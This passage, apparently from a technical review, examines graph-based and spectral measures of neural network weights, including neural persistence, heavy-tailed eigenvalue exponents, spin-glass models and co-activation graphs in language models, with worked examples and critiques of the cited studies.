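1. Divide every absolute weight by the largest absolute weight in the whole network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take two neighbouring layers and remove all edges between them. Each neuron is now a separate piece.
3. Put the edges back from strongest to weakest. When an edge of weight w joins two pieces, record w. Skip any edge whose two neurons already belong to the same piece.
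4. Combine the recorded weights into one number.

All pieces exist from the start, at threshold 1, so a piece that merges at weight w has lasted for 1 − w. With the usual exponent of 2, neural persistence is:

NP = √( Σ (1 − w)² )

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and the largest weight in the network belongs to this layer:

| Edge | Scaled weight | What happens | (1 − w)² |
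|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 1.0 | joins x₁ and h₁ | 0 |
| x₁ to h₂ | 0.8 | adds h₂ to the piece | 0.04 |
| x₂ to h₁ | 0.5 | adds x₂ to the piece | 0.25 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 0.2 | both neurons already joined | not counted |

One piece is left at the end and never merges with another. In their algorithm for convolutional layers, Rieck and colleagues record it as ending at 0, so it adds 1 to the sum. The persistence is then √1.29, or about 1.14. In the proof of their upper bound, the last piece ends at the smallest weight, which would give √0.93, or about 0.96. Later work and the calculations below use the first version. To make layers of different sizes comparable, the persistence is divided by √(n + m − 1) for n inputs and m outputs, which gives 0.66 here. The score for a whole network is the average over its layers.

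The three counted edges form the layer's maximum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the neurons without loops and has the greatest total weight. No other edge affects the result, so the weight of 0.2 could take any value from 0 to 0.5 without changing the persistence. In larger layers, the tree contains only a tiny share of the weights. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 650 neurons has 509,600 weights, but its tree contains only 1,433 of them, or 0.3%.

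Multiplying all the weights in a network by the same number doesn't change its persistence, but rescaling a single ReLU neuron can, even though the network still computes the same function. If rescaling a neuron in a distant layer makes the network's largest weight 100 times larger, the scaled weights in the example fall to 0.01, 0.008, 0.005 and 0.002, and the layer's persistence rises from 1.14 to 1.99, close to its maximum of 2.

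### Telling networks apart and stopping training

Rieck and colleagues first tested neural persistence on perceptrons, networks with no hidden layer, trained on MNIST. Across 100 runs of each kind, its values for trained perceptrons differed clearly from those for random matrices and for perceptrons whose training had diverged. It also separated perceptrons with about 91% accuracy from those with 38–65%, which the researchers had deliberately trained with an unsuitable learning rate. As expected, the clustering coefficient did not separate these two groups, because it is normally zero in layered graphs.

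In deeper networks, neural persistence appeared to vary with the training method. Rieck and colleagues trained 50 networks on MNIST with each method, all with two hidden layers of 650 neurons. Persistence was higher with batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's pre-activations during training, and higher still with dropout. Test accuracy followed the same trend.

Rieck and colleagues proposed using neural persistence mainly for early stopping, which ends training before a network begins to memorise its examples. The standard method sets some labelled data aside and stops training when the error on it no longer falls. Their rule instead stops training when persistence has not grown for a chosen number of passes over the training data, so they can train on all the labelled examples. On Fashion-MNIST, they simulated 625 combinations of this waiting time and the time before monitoring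 begins. On average, their rule stopped 0.53 passes earlier than the standard one and reduced accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. When they randomly permuted most of the labels, the standard rule stopped late or not at all and the networks overfitted, while the persistence rule remained stable.

Their results were less reliable elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points in some settings, but in others training ran for up to 15 more passes, out of a maximum of 80. In a convolutional network, using persistence to decide when to stop training lowered accuracy by up to 4 percentage points.

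High persistence also doesn't indicate a good network. Rieck and colleagues gave some networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons starting weights that produced a normalised persistence of 0.90, compared with 0.38 for the Glorot method. After training on Fashion-MNIST, the networks whose persistence ended between 0.90 and 0.95 had validation accuracies from 9.8% to 86.3%. The level of persistence is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, so the stopping rule depends on persistence levelling off.

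Rieck and colleagues tried a simpler statistic in the stopping rule, the norm of all the weights, which for an exponent of 2 is the square root of their summed squares. The rule never triggered with this statistic, and they took this as a sign that persistence captures information otherwise hidden among the weights. But if the norm keeps growing throughout training, a rule that triggers only when growth ends will never trigger, so this comparison provides little evidence about other simple statistics.

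### Why persistence follows the variance

*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) compared neural persistence with the variance of the scaled weights. As the spanning tree is built, the first edge to reach any neuron is its strongest. This edge always joins two separate pieces, because the neuron is not yet connected to anything, so the tree contains the strongest edge of every neuron. Girrbach and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound on neural persistence that depends only on each neuron's largest weight. On 10,000 random matrices, the bound differed from the true value by about 1% on average.

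Each neuron's largest weight depends first on the distribution of all the weights. In trained networks, the mean and variance of the scaled weights tend to fall together, which lowers each neuron's largest weight and so raises persistence. For a given distribution, only the placement of the large weights can change persistence.

A hypothetical layer with three inputs and three outputs shows how the placement of weights can matter. Four of its weights are 1 and the other five are 0.1. If the four strong edges connect the same two inputs to the same two outputs, they form a loop. The tree can then include only three of them and needs two weak edges, so the persistence is √(1 + 0.81 + 0.81), or about 1.62. In any other arrangement, the tree includes all four strong edges and the persistence is about 1.35. The mean and variance are the same in both cases, so persistence can in principle differ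 between layers when they do not, although only 9 of the 126 possible arrangements contain the loop.

Girrbach and colleagues then checked whether placement matters in trained networks. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, which includes handwritten letters, and trained 20 networks for every combination of dataset, depth, width and activation function. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and tested whether persistence changed:

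| Weight matrix | Settings in which shuffling changed persistence |
|---|---|
| Networks with no hidden layer | all |
| First layer of deeper networks | 60 of 72 |
| Later layers of deeper networks | 0 of 144 |

With 20 networks per setting, such a test can miss small effects. But most of the changes in later layers were below 0.02, about as large as the differences between networks that started from different random weights. Placement probably matters more near the input because some pixels are much more informative than others, so large weights are concentrated on their connections.

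Because the placement of the weights has no effect on persistence, only their distribution matters. For each architecture and dataset, Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line relating persistence to the logarithm of the variance of the weights. In all 72 settings, the line explained at least 93% of the variation in persistence between networks, and usually more than 98%. They conclude that in deep networks, persistence is roughly equivalent to the variance of the weights.

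Part of this close fit may come from the scaling, since both quantities are computed after dividing by the network's largest weight. If that weight is 10% larger in one network than in another and all the others are equal, the variance of the scaled weights is about 17% lower in the first network and persistence is higher. Repeating the comparison with unscaled weights would show how much of the fit depends on the largest weight. Such a dependence would not make persistence a better measure of structure, because the largest weight is an even simpler statistic than the variance.

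The variance can also be used for the same practical purposes as persistence. Using it to decide when to stop training added 1.3 to 2.3 passes through the data on average, depending on the dataset, and raised accuracy by 0.002 to 0.019 percentage points compared with using persistence. On MNIST, both measures separated networks trained with dropout, with batch normalisation and with neither. On Fashion-MNIST, neither measure separated them, so Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the original result was specific to MNIST. They also could not reproduce the early-stopping results of Rieck and colleagues, despite contacting them and using their code to compute persistence. Girrbach and colleagues suspect this is because the two groups trained their networks differently.

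Shuffling the weights in later layers leaves their persistence unchanged, but this does not mean those layers are random. Jankowski and colleagues found that shuffling all the weights in a layer reduced the accuracy of their small image classifiers to chance. A working network can therefore have the same persistence as a shuffled copy that can no longer do the task.

### Deep graph persistence

Girrbach and colleagues proposed deep graph persistence, a replacement for neural persistence meant to depend less on the variance of the weights and to consider all the layers together. It first standardises the weights in each layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then takes the absolute values and divides them by the largest one in the network.

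The next step reduces the whole network to a single table of connections between inputs and outputs. A path is only as strong as its weakest edge, and the connection between an input a and an output b is as strong as the best path between them:

S(a, b) = max over paths from a to b of (min over edges on the path of the edge weight)

If one path has edges of 0.9 and 0.3 and another has edges of 0.5 and 0.6, their strengths are 0.3 and 0.5, so the connection has strength 0.5. Deep graph persistence is the neural persistence of this table. A network with 784 input pixels and ten classes always gives a 784 by 10 table, whatever its hidden layers.

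The new measure showed no clear relationship with the variance, but it was no better as a stopping rule than persistence or the variance. It is also still sensitive to rescaling. If a path runs through one ReLU neuron along two edges of weight 1, rescaling the neuron by a factor of 10 lowers the weakest edge to 0.1. Standardising whole layers doesn't undo a change to a single neuron. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that judging how well a network generalises, or even whether its training has converged, remains difficult without data.

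They had more success after adding data. In this version, each edge carries the absolute value of its weight multiplied by the activation of the sending neuron, so every image produces a different graph. They used the graphs to detect whether a batch of images contained corrupted ones. In batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the method detected normally distributed noise 50.9% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the best alternative. It detected blur less often than that alternative (10.8% compared with 17.8%), and on Fashion-MNIST the network's output probabilities detected the same kind of noise slightly better.

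A further comparison on MNIST tested the two repairs separately and together. An earlier method that applies neural persistence to activity-weighted graphs detected noise in 37.2% of batches of 100 images. Standardising the layers raised this to 75.1%, and tracing paths through the whole network without standardising raised it to 67.7%. Doing both raised it to 79.2%, so standardising alone, a simple correction for each layer's mean and spread, produced most of the gain.

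Other researchers apply persistent homology to activations without using the weights. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) treats a language model's activations for different tokens (words or parts of words) as points, joins nearby points first, and tracks both connected pieces and loops.

### A test for other graph measures

Researchers can apply the comparison with variance to any graph measure. They first predict the outcome of interest, such as accuracy or the damage from an ablation, using only the mean and variance of the weights. They then check whether adding the graph measure improves predictions for networks not used in the fitting. If it doesn't, the simpler statistics are enough.

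A measure of a single neuron should be compared with simple statistics of that neuron's own weights. Incoming node strength fails this test because it is the mean of the neuron's incoming weights multiplied by their number. Relative clusterability does better because its comparison with shuffled copies already controls for the weight distribution. Passing the test shows only that a measure contains information about the weights beyond simple statistics, and that information may be unrelated to the network's function.

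In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, Gogulapati (2026) ran a similar comparison with a different topological summary. Gogulapati treated each neuron's incoming weights as the coordinates of a point, joined the points in order of distance, and tracked the connected pieces and loops. The comparison covered 15 networks with five hidden layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST. Five networks used the correct labels, five used fixed random labels, and five used random labels that changed with every pass over the data.

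In the third hidden layer, with every neuron's weights scaled to the same length, the loops lasted longer when the labels were correct. Their total persistence, averaged over training, was 4.36, compared with 2.74 for fixed random labels and 2.58 for changing ones. The differences had the same direction for all five sets of starting weights. But with only five sets, the statistical test could not give a p-value below 0.0625, even before correction for multiple comparisons.

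Gogulapati then tried to identify the type of labels from measurements taken during the first five passes. The ordinary measurements included the sizes of the weights, the distances between neurons' weights, the largest singular values, and the training loss:

| Measurements used | Networks classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Topological | 60.0% |
| Ordinary | 66.7% |
| Both | 60.0% |

Topology added nothing here, but the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit. The difference between 60.0% and 66.7% is one network out of 15, and each classifier was trained on only 12 networks, with 1,090 topological features. The two kinds of random labels were probably almost impossible to tell apart so early, because networks with fixed random labels fitted only about 30% of them even after 50 passes. A method that always identified the networks trained on correct labels and guessed between the other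 two types would score 66.7% on average. A fairer test would need many more networks and measurements from later in training, when the networks with fixed random labels have begun to memorise them.

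## Eigenvalue spectra and spin models of the weights

Another way to summarise a layer is to treat its graph as a matrix and compute the eigenvalues. Because no edge joins two inputs or two outputs, the adjacency matrix (the table of edge weights between all pairs of nodes) contains only the weight matrix W, its transpose and two blocks of zeros:

A = ( 0  W ; Wᵀ  0 )

The non-zero eigenvalues of A come in pairs, +s and −s, one pair for each non-zero singular value s of W. For each singular value s, the layer turns one pattern of inputs into one pattern of outputs and multiplies the pattern's length by s.

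In the six-neuron network that illustrated clustering, the weights into one hidden neuron are 4 and 1, and those into the other are 1 and 4. This layer has singular values 5 and 3, so its graph has eigenvalues 5, 3, −3 and −5. The singular value 5 corresponds to the input (1, 1), which the layer maps to (5, 5), and 3 corresponds to (1, −1), which it maps to (3, −3).

The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared weights, here 34, but the individual values depend on how the weights are arranged in the matrix. Four of the six arrangements of these weights have the singular values 5.83 and 0 instead. The weight spectrum can therefore differ between layers whose weights have the same variance, whereas neural persistence rarely differed between such layers in deep networks.

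### The spectrum of a random layer

Nobody can predict the individual entries of a random matrix, but the spectrum of a large one is almost completely predictable. Marchenko and Pastur derived it in 1967. Suppose W has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and its entries are independent draws with mean 0 and variance σ². Let Q = N/M, and let λ stand for the squared singular values divided by N. For large matrices, the density of λ is:

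ρ(λ) = Q / (2πσ²) × √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

This holds between the two edges

λ± = σ² (1 ± 1/√Q)²

and the density is zero outside them. If the variance is 1 and the matrix has four times as many rows as columns, all the eigenvalues lie between about 0.25 and 2.25. For a square matrix, they lie between 0 and 4.

The upper edge is sharp even in matrices of ordinary size. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that the largest eigenvalue differs from the edge by at most about 0.02 in the layers they study. An eigenvalue far above the edge, called a spike, is therefore strong evidence that the weights are not independent draws with mean 0 and equal variance.

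Martin and Mahoney trained a network with three layers of 512 ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10 and examined one of its square weight matrices. Before training, the eigenvalues lay between 0 and about 3.2. After training, most still formed a bulk of about the same width, but several spikes had appeared, the largest at about 7.2. The sum of the squared weights had hardly changed, so the spikes came from a change in how the weights were arranged.

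However, a spike can have a trivial cause, such as a small shift shared by all the weights. A random layer of 512 by 512 weights with a standard deviation of 0.044 has a largest singular value of about 2. Adding 0.005 to every weight increases the average squared weight by only about 1.3%, but raises the largest singular value to about 3. Martin and Mahoney don't subtract the mean before computing the spectrum, so such a shift would look like learned structure. The digit network of Testolin and colleagues has a shift of this kind. Repeating the calculation with the mean removed would identify the spikes it causes.

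### From spikes to heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney found that old and newer networks differ markedly. They retrained LeNet5, a digit classifier from the 1990s, to 99.25% test accuracy. It has a fully connected layer of 2,450 by 500 weights. The Marchenko-Pastur curve fits most of the layer's spectrum well, up to an edge at about 3.5. A few eigenvalues lie just beyond the edge, and clear spikes extend to about 25.

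No such edge is visible in AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. The density of the eigenvalues falls off gradually up to about 30, with no gap between bulk and spikes. Martin and Mahoney call this a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are much more common than in a bell curve. They found similar tails in nearly all the large networks they examined.

They explain this by proposing that training itself restrains a network from fitting noise, even without an explicit penalty such as weight decay, which they call self-regularisation. In a small network, a few spikes carry the signal and the random bulk is noise. In a large, well-trained one, they argue, the weights are correlated at every scale, so no threshold separates signal from noise. They order spectra into five phases, from fully random through spikes to heavy-tailed, and add a sixth, pathological phase in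 which a few huge eigenvalues dominate and most of the others vanish.

They produced all the phases in a small version of AlexNet by changing the training settings. Reducing the batch size, the number of images per training step, from 500 to 2 moved the spectrum from random to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose. But a batch size of 2 means 250 times as many steps in each pass over the data. Comparing networks whose weights had moved the same distance would show whether batch size matters apart from its effect on that distance.

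### Fitting the exponent

To compare heavy tails, Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

If α is 2, eigenvalues around 20 have a quarter of the density of those around 10. If α is 4, they have a sixteenth. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. For n eigenvalues above a cutoff λ_min, the standard estimate, without a correction for the largest value, is:

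α = 1 + n / Σᵢ ln(λᵢ / λ_min)

The software tries many cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve.

The cutoff can change α considerably. If the four largest eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8, α is 1.96 with a cutoff of 1, 2.44 with a cutoff of 2, and 3.89 with a cutoff of 4. Real layers have hundreds of eigenvalues, which makes the estimate more stable, but the tail may still contain few of them. In some layers, the distance has no clear minimum, so quite different cutoffs fit about equally well.

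Martin and Mahoney considered estimates of α reliable only between about 1.5 and 3.5. Over 80% of the roughly 100 layers they fitted in published image and language networks had an α between 2 and 4. For the image networks, they also tried exponential and log-normal curves, but a power law, sometimes with a cut-off tail, always fitted better.

They associate α values near 2 with the best-trained layers. Values well above 6 suggest that a layer has learned little for its size or that its spectrum doesn't follow a power law at all. This interpretation doesn't hold across different network designs. AlexNet's final layer has an α of 3.02, while the final layer of ResNet-152, a much more accurate network from 2015, has an α of 3.52.

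### Tests on published models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested whether spectra can rank models without any training or test data. They took networks that others had published and compared several measures with the reported accuracies. Their main measure, weighted alpha, also includes the largest eigenvalue of each of the L layers:

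α̂ = (1/L) Σₗ αₗ log λ_max,ₗ

Lower values should mean better models. The table shows R² for weighted alpha and two ordinary measures of weight size, the Frobenius norm, which depends on the sum of the squared weights, and the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. R² is the share of variation in test error that a straight line explains.

| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
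|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

All three measures do well, and the spectral norm beats weighted alpha in two of the four series. The series are small and easy to rank. All three measures rank the five ResNets correctly, but so would counting layers, because the deeper ResNets are more accurate. The 19 networks of the ResNet-1K series are a harder test, and weighted alpha has its clearest advantage there.

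Simple statistics of the weights can also predict accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports an R² above 0.98 for predictors that used such statistics to rank small convolutional networks. The paper's collection contains 120,000 networks trained on four image datasets. The predictors had to be trained on networks of known accuracy, which weighted alpha doesn't require. Still, a high correlation with accuracy is not evidence that the shape of the tail holds special information.

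OpenAI's original GPT and the small version of GPT-2 have the same number of layers, but GPT-2 was trained on more and better text. Weighted alpha wrongly ranks GPT as the better model, with 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2. The plain exponent α ranks them correctly, rising as high as 12 in some of GPT's layers but never exceeding 6 in GPT-2. Martin and colleagues trace the error to unusually small spectral norms in many of GPT's layers, which make its weighted alpha misleadingly low.

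The reverse happens among the larger versions of GPT-2. As the models grow, weighted alpha falls as it should, from 9.74 to 7.67 to 7.17, but the average α hardly changes (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81). Someone with an unfamiliar model and no test data would not know which measure to trust. The largest of these models has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The exponents of single layers may be more useful than the averages. In the VGG networks, α rises from about 2 in the first convolutional layers to about 5 in the last ones, then falls back to between 2 and 2.5 in the fully connected layers. In ResNet-152, it stays near 2 almost until the end. A layer whose exponent stands out from those of its neighbours is a reasonable place to look for a problem in training. The exponent could also guide how much to prune from each layer or how much weight decay to apply to it. Justifying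 such a rule would require comparing it with rules based on the norm of each layer, using the same total amount of pruning or decay.

An unusual exponent doesn't always affect accuracy, though. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, two layers had exponents far above 6. Compressing the network removed these outliers, which Martin and colleagues regard as an improvement, but accuracy fell slightly, from 91.45% to 91.02%.

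### Trends that reverse

Some of the clearest evidence against using α as a general score comes from its inventors, Martin and Mahoney. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) analysed about 150 networks from a competition to predict how well networks perform on new data. Of these, 96 classified CIFAR-10 images and 54 classified photographs of house numbers. The networks came in groups, and those in each group had the same depth but differed in batch size, dropout and weight decay.

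Within every group, a lower α went with higher accuracy, as the theory predicts. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled all the house-number networks, a higher α went with higher accuracy. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two shallow networks have α values of 3.0 and 2.8 and accuracies of 90% and 91%, while two deep ones have α values of 3.6 and 3.4 and accuracies of 94% and 95%. At each depth, the network with the lower α is more accurate, but the deep networks have both higher α and higher accuracy than the shallow ones.

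Martin and Mahoney propose weighted alpha as the remedy, because the reversal disappears when they use it. The averages within groups make this less convincing. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if a measure and accuracy put every pair of networks in the same order, and −1 if they always disagree:

| Measure | CIFAR-10, R² | CIFAR-10, rank correlation | House numbers, R² | House numbers, rank correlation |
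|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.55 | −0.41 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| Spectral norm | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| Distance from a power law | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.71 | −0.66 |

On CIFAR-10, weighted alpha was almost useless within groups. It multiplies α by a quantity based on the spectral norm. As accuracy rises, α falls and the spectral norm grows, so the two effects can cancel. On house numbers, the quality of the power-law fit predicted accuracy better than the exponent α did. Plain α is the most consistent of these measures, but only for comparing networks of the same design trained with different settings.

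### Heavy tails without learning

A heavy-tailed spectrum doesn't require learning at all. If the entries of a matrix are independent draws from a distribution whose own tail falls off as x^(−1−μ), the spectrum has a heavy tail too. For μ below 2, its exponent is:

α = 1 + μ/2

Martin and Mahoney confirmed this in 2018 on random matrices with 1,000 columns. With μ = 1.9, α is 1.95, the same value they measured in a fully connected layer of a VGG network. They point out that a heavy-tailed spectrum doesn't show that the weights themselves have a heavy-tailed distribution. The spectrum could come from the arrangement of the weights, a few very large weights, or both. Shuffling the entries of the trained matrix would separate these causes. Differences in scale between ReLU neurons can also change α without changing the function the network computes.

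The link between α and accuracy therefore needs a theoretical explanation. Martin and Hinrichs propose one in *SETOL* (2025), short for "semi-empirical theory of learning". It extends an old model from statistical physics in which a "student" perceptron learns to imitate a "teacher" perceptron. SETOL replaces the perceptrons with whole weight matrices and uses a real trained layer as the teacher, which makes the theory semi-empirical. Martin and Hinrichs derive a formula for the layer's quality from its spectrum, using approximations that hold at high temperature (with a lot of randomness in learning). They also report experiments that check the main assumptions.

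The theory gives a reason why α and weighted alpha might reflect quality. But it takes the trained layer as given, so it is less suited to explaining why training produces a particular exponent. It also covers only one layer at a time, and "quality" here means performance on new data, not what the layer computes.

### What the spectrum leaves out

Fitting α discards every eigenvalue below the cutoff, on the assumption that the important information is in the tail. The title of *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), a random matrix analysis of transformers, states the opposing view. A small singular value can matter because its effect also depends on the inputs. If the two inputs to the layer with singular values 5 and 3 always have equal size and opposite signs, the layer multiplies every input by 3, and the larger singular value has no effect. Computing how much of the activations lies along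 each input pattern would show which singular values the network uses.

The spectrum also contains no information about what the patterns are. If all the input and output patterns of a trained layer were replaced with random ones while keeping the singular values, the Marchenko-Pastur fit, the spikes and α would not change, but the network would almost certainly stop working. Spectra can therefore help identify which layers training has changed and how strongly, but not whether a layer detects strokes, faces or grammatical errors.

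The discarded patterns, called singular vectors, are a better place to look for such information. In the first layer of a digit classifier, a researcher can display each input pattern as an image, like a receptive field. Martin and Mahoney also define scores for how concentrated a pattern is on a few neurons. One score divides the sum of the entries' absolute values by the largest absolute value, which gives 1 for a pattern on a single neuron and 512 for one spread evenly over 512 neurons. A spike with a low score would point to specific neurons, which researchers could ablate.

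### A network as a magnet

Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, used the adjacency matrix of the whole network instead of one layer. They replaced each neuron with a spin, a tiny magnet that can only point up (+1) or down (−1), and used the weights as the forces between spins. The energy of a configuration is:

H = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

Here σᵢ is the direction of spin i, and Jᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, or zero if they have no connection. A positive weight lowers the energy when its two spins agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ.

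The first layer of the small invented network from earlier has weights of 2 (x₁ to h₁), −3 (x₂ to h₁), 1 (x₁ to h₂) and 1 (x₂ to h₂). The two strongest weights are satisfied when x₁ points the same way as h₁ and x₂ points the opposite way. But then x₁ and x₂ point in opposite directions, so h₂ cannot match both, as its two positive weights require. Physicists call this conflict frustration. Because of it, four of the 16 configurations share the lowest energy, −5. The layer with weights 4, 1, 1 and 4 has no such conflict, and only two configurations, all spins up and all spins down, have the lowest energy.

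With thousands of random weights, frustration creates a huge number of different low-energy states. A material of this kind is a spin glass. If one cooled many identical copies of it quickly, they would settle into different states. At high temperature, the spins flip freely and each one averages zero. The glass appears below a critical temperature T_c. For an untrained network with L weight matrices and layers of equal width, Barney and colleagues derived:

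T_c = √(2C cos(π / (L + 2)))

C is the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of inputs per neuron. With C = 1 and four weight matrices, T_c is about 1.32, and it approaches 1.41 as the network gets deeper.

This formula describes an average over random networks. For a single trained network, Barney and colleagues used the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations, which relate the average direction mᵢ of each spin to those of its neighbours. Near the critical temperature, they simplify to:

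mᵢ = (1/T) Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ mⱼ − (1/T²) Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ² mᵢ

The second term removes the influence that a spin exerts on itself through its neighbours. At high temperature, the only solution is zero for every spin. T_c is the temperature at which another solution first appears, and the number of solutions that appear there shows what kind of order forms.

### How training changes the glass

Barney and colleagues trained two types of network on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. The networks with ReLU neurons reached an error rate of 1.9%, and those whose neurons could only output +1 or −1, like spins, reached 2.7%. Both types started as spin glasses, with a very large number of solutions appearing at T_c. Early in training, a few eigenvalues separated from the rest, and the glass transition was replaced by one with a single solution and its mirror image, with every spin flipped. T_c then grew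 as a power of training time.

With a learning rate 100 times smaller, T_c stayed nearly constant for several passes over the data before rising. Barney and colleagues interpret this as a change from lazy learning, in which the weights barely move, to rich learning, in which the network develops new structure.

The largest eigenvalue of J grew substantially, while the largest sum of squared weights on any neuron changed by at most 1.2%, so larger weights alone don't explain the rise in T_c. This makes T_c more informative than weight variance. But it doesn't measure accuracy, because it kept rising, more slowly, after the error rate had levelled off. It also depends on the scale of the weights. In the network with ±1 neurons, doubling every weight and bias would double T_c without changing any predictions.

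### What the hidden order represents

Barney and colleagues speculate that the new phase has a "hidden order" that encodes the classification task. A single solution and its mirror image can't directly represent ten digits. More solutions may appear at lower temperatures, where the paper's simplified equations no longer hold.

The spin model also differs from the network in ways that make such an encoding hard to interpret. In the network, an image fixes the input neurons, and signals travel only forwards. In the spin model, the input spins can flip like all the others, and the output spins influence them through the hidden layers. The energy leaves out the biases and the activation function, so the spin models of the ReLU network and the one with ±1 neurons follow the same equations.

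Part of the order might be unrelated to digits. If training shifts all the weights slightly upwards, the spins tend to align. If it shifts them downwards, spins in neighbouring layers tend to point in opposite directions. Either shift would separate an eigenvalue from the rest and raise T_c. The solution assigns a number to every neuron, including each input pixel, so displaying the pixels' numbers as an image would show whether they contain anything like a digit or only a uniform shift. Training the same networks on randomly labelled digits would show whether the spin glass also disappears when there is no rule to learn.

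## Graphs of co-active neurons in language models

Co-activation graphs use correlations between neurons' activations as edges, so they depend on the network's inputs, unlike neural persistence, spectra and spin models. Pre-activations also depend on the inputs, but they describe single neurons rather than pairs. Co-activation graphs also avoid the problem of scale, because rescaling a ReLU neuron multiplies its activations by a positive number, which doesn't change its correlations with other neurons. However, an edge no longer represents a path that a signal can take through the network.

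### Image classifiers

Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, built co-activation graphs of three image classifiers. They ran each network on its test images and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons in any two layers, using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. They averaged each convolutional channel's activations over all positions in the image. They deleted every edge with a correlation below 0.3. For MobileNetV2, a convolutional network with 94.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, this left 184,144 edges among 4,012 nodes, or about 2% of all possible pairs.

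The graph includes the output neurons, so each class of image is a node and belongs to a community. The Louvain algorithm put aeroplanes, ships, trucks and cars in one community, deer, dogs and horses in a second, and frogs, birds and cats in a third. Ten runs gave the same result. The two animal communities merged at a setting that favours larger communities. On Fashion MNIST, shirts, T-shirts, coats and pullovers formed one community, and shoes and bags formed another.

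These groups make sense, but they may reveal little about the hidden layers. A network that sometimes confuses cats with dogs gives both classes higher scores on the same images, so the two output neurons correlate directly. Clustering the ten outputs alone might produce the same groups. A stronger test would remove the hidden neurons in the vehicle community and check whether the network gets worse at classifying vehicles in particular. Horta and colleagues suggest such an experiment but leave it for future work.

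Removing the neurons with the highest PageRank centrality first lowered accuracy quickly in all three networks, while removing those with the lowest first had little effect initially. The results for node strength, another centrality measure, varied by dataset. Removing the strongest neurons first did more damage on CIFAR-10, removing the weakest first did more damage on Fashion MNIST, and the order hardly mattered for handwritten digits.

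The two centralities disagree more than one would expect. PageRank scores each node by how often a random walker visits it, where the walker moves along edges and occasionally jumps to a random node. Without jumps, a walker on an undirected graph visits each node in proportion to its strength, so the two rankings should be similar. Perhaps the software gave each edge a direction, which could favour some layers over others. Comparing central neurons with random ones from the same layers would show whether PageRank had found important neurons or only important layers. Horta and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.3 influences both analyses and that averaging over positions loses information.

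### A separate graph for every text

A language model processes a text as a series of tokens, so a single text already provides hundreds of activation values per neuron. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, used this to build a separate co-activation graph for every text. They recorded the hidden state at one layer, meaning the contents of the residual stream, and computed the Pearson correlation between every two of its entries over the text's tokens. If hᵢ(t) is entry i at token t and h̄ᵢ is its average over the text, the edge weight is:

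aᵢⱼ = Σₜ (hᵢ(t) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(t) − h̄ⱼ) / √( Σₜ (hᵢ(t) − h̄ᵢ)² × Σₜ (hⱼ(t) − h̄ⱼ)² )

For example, if one entry takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 over four tokens and another takes 2, 1, 4 and 3, the edge between them has weight 0.6.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the graph reveals how well the model predicts the text. Their measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) Σₖ log p(xₖ) )

Here p(xₖ) is the probability the model gave the actual next token, and t is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

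They collected about 10,000 web texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens for each model and removed the 1% with the highest and the 1% with the lowest perplexity. On 80% of the texts, they trained a probe, a small separate model that takes the correlations as input and estimates the perplexity. One version was linear and the other was an MLP with 32 hidden neurons. They trained the same kinds of probe on activations for comparison. These are the R² values on the remaining texts:

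| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, MLP | Graph, linear | Graph, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The middle layers were the most informative. Deleting the weakest 90% of edges hardly reduced R², and it was still above 0.6 with only 1% of edges left. Sparse graphs made it feasible to study larger models, and R² reached 0.91 in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

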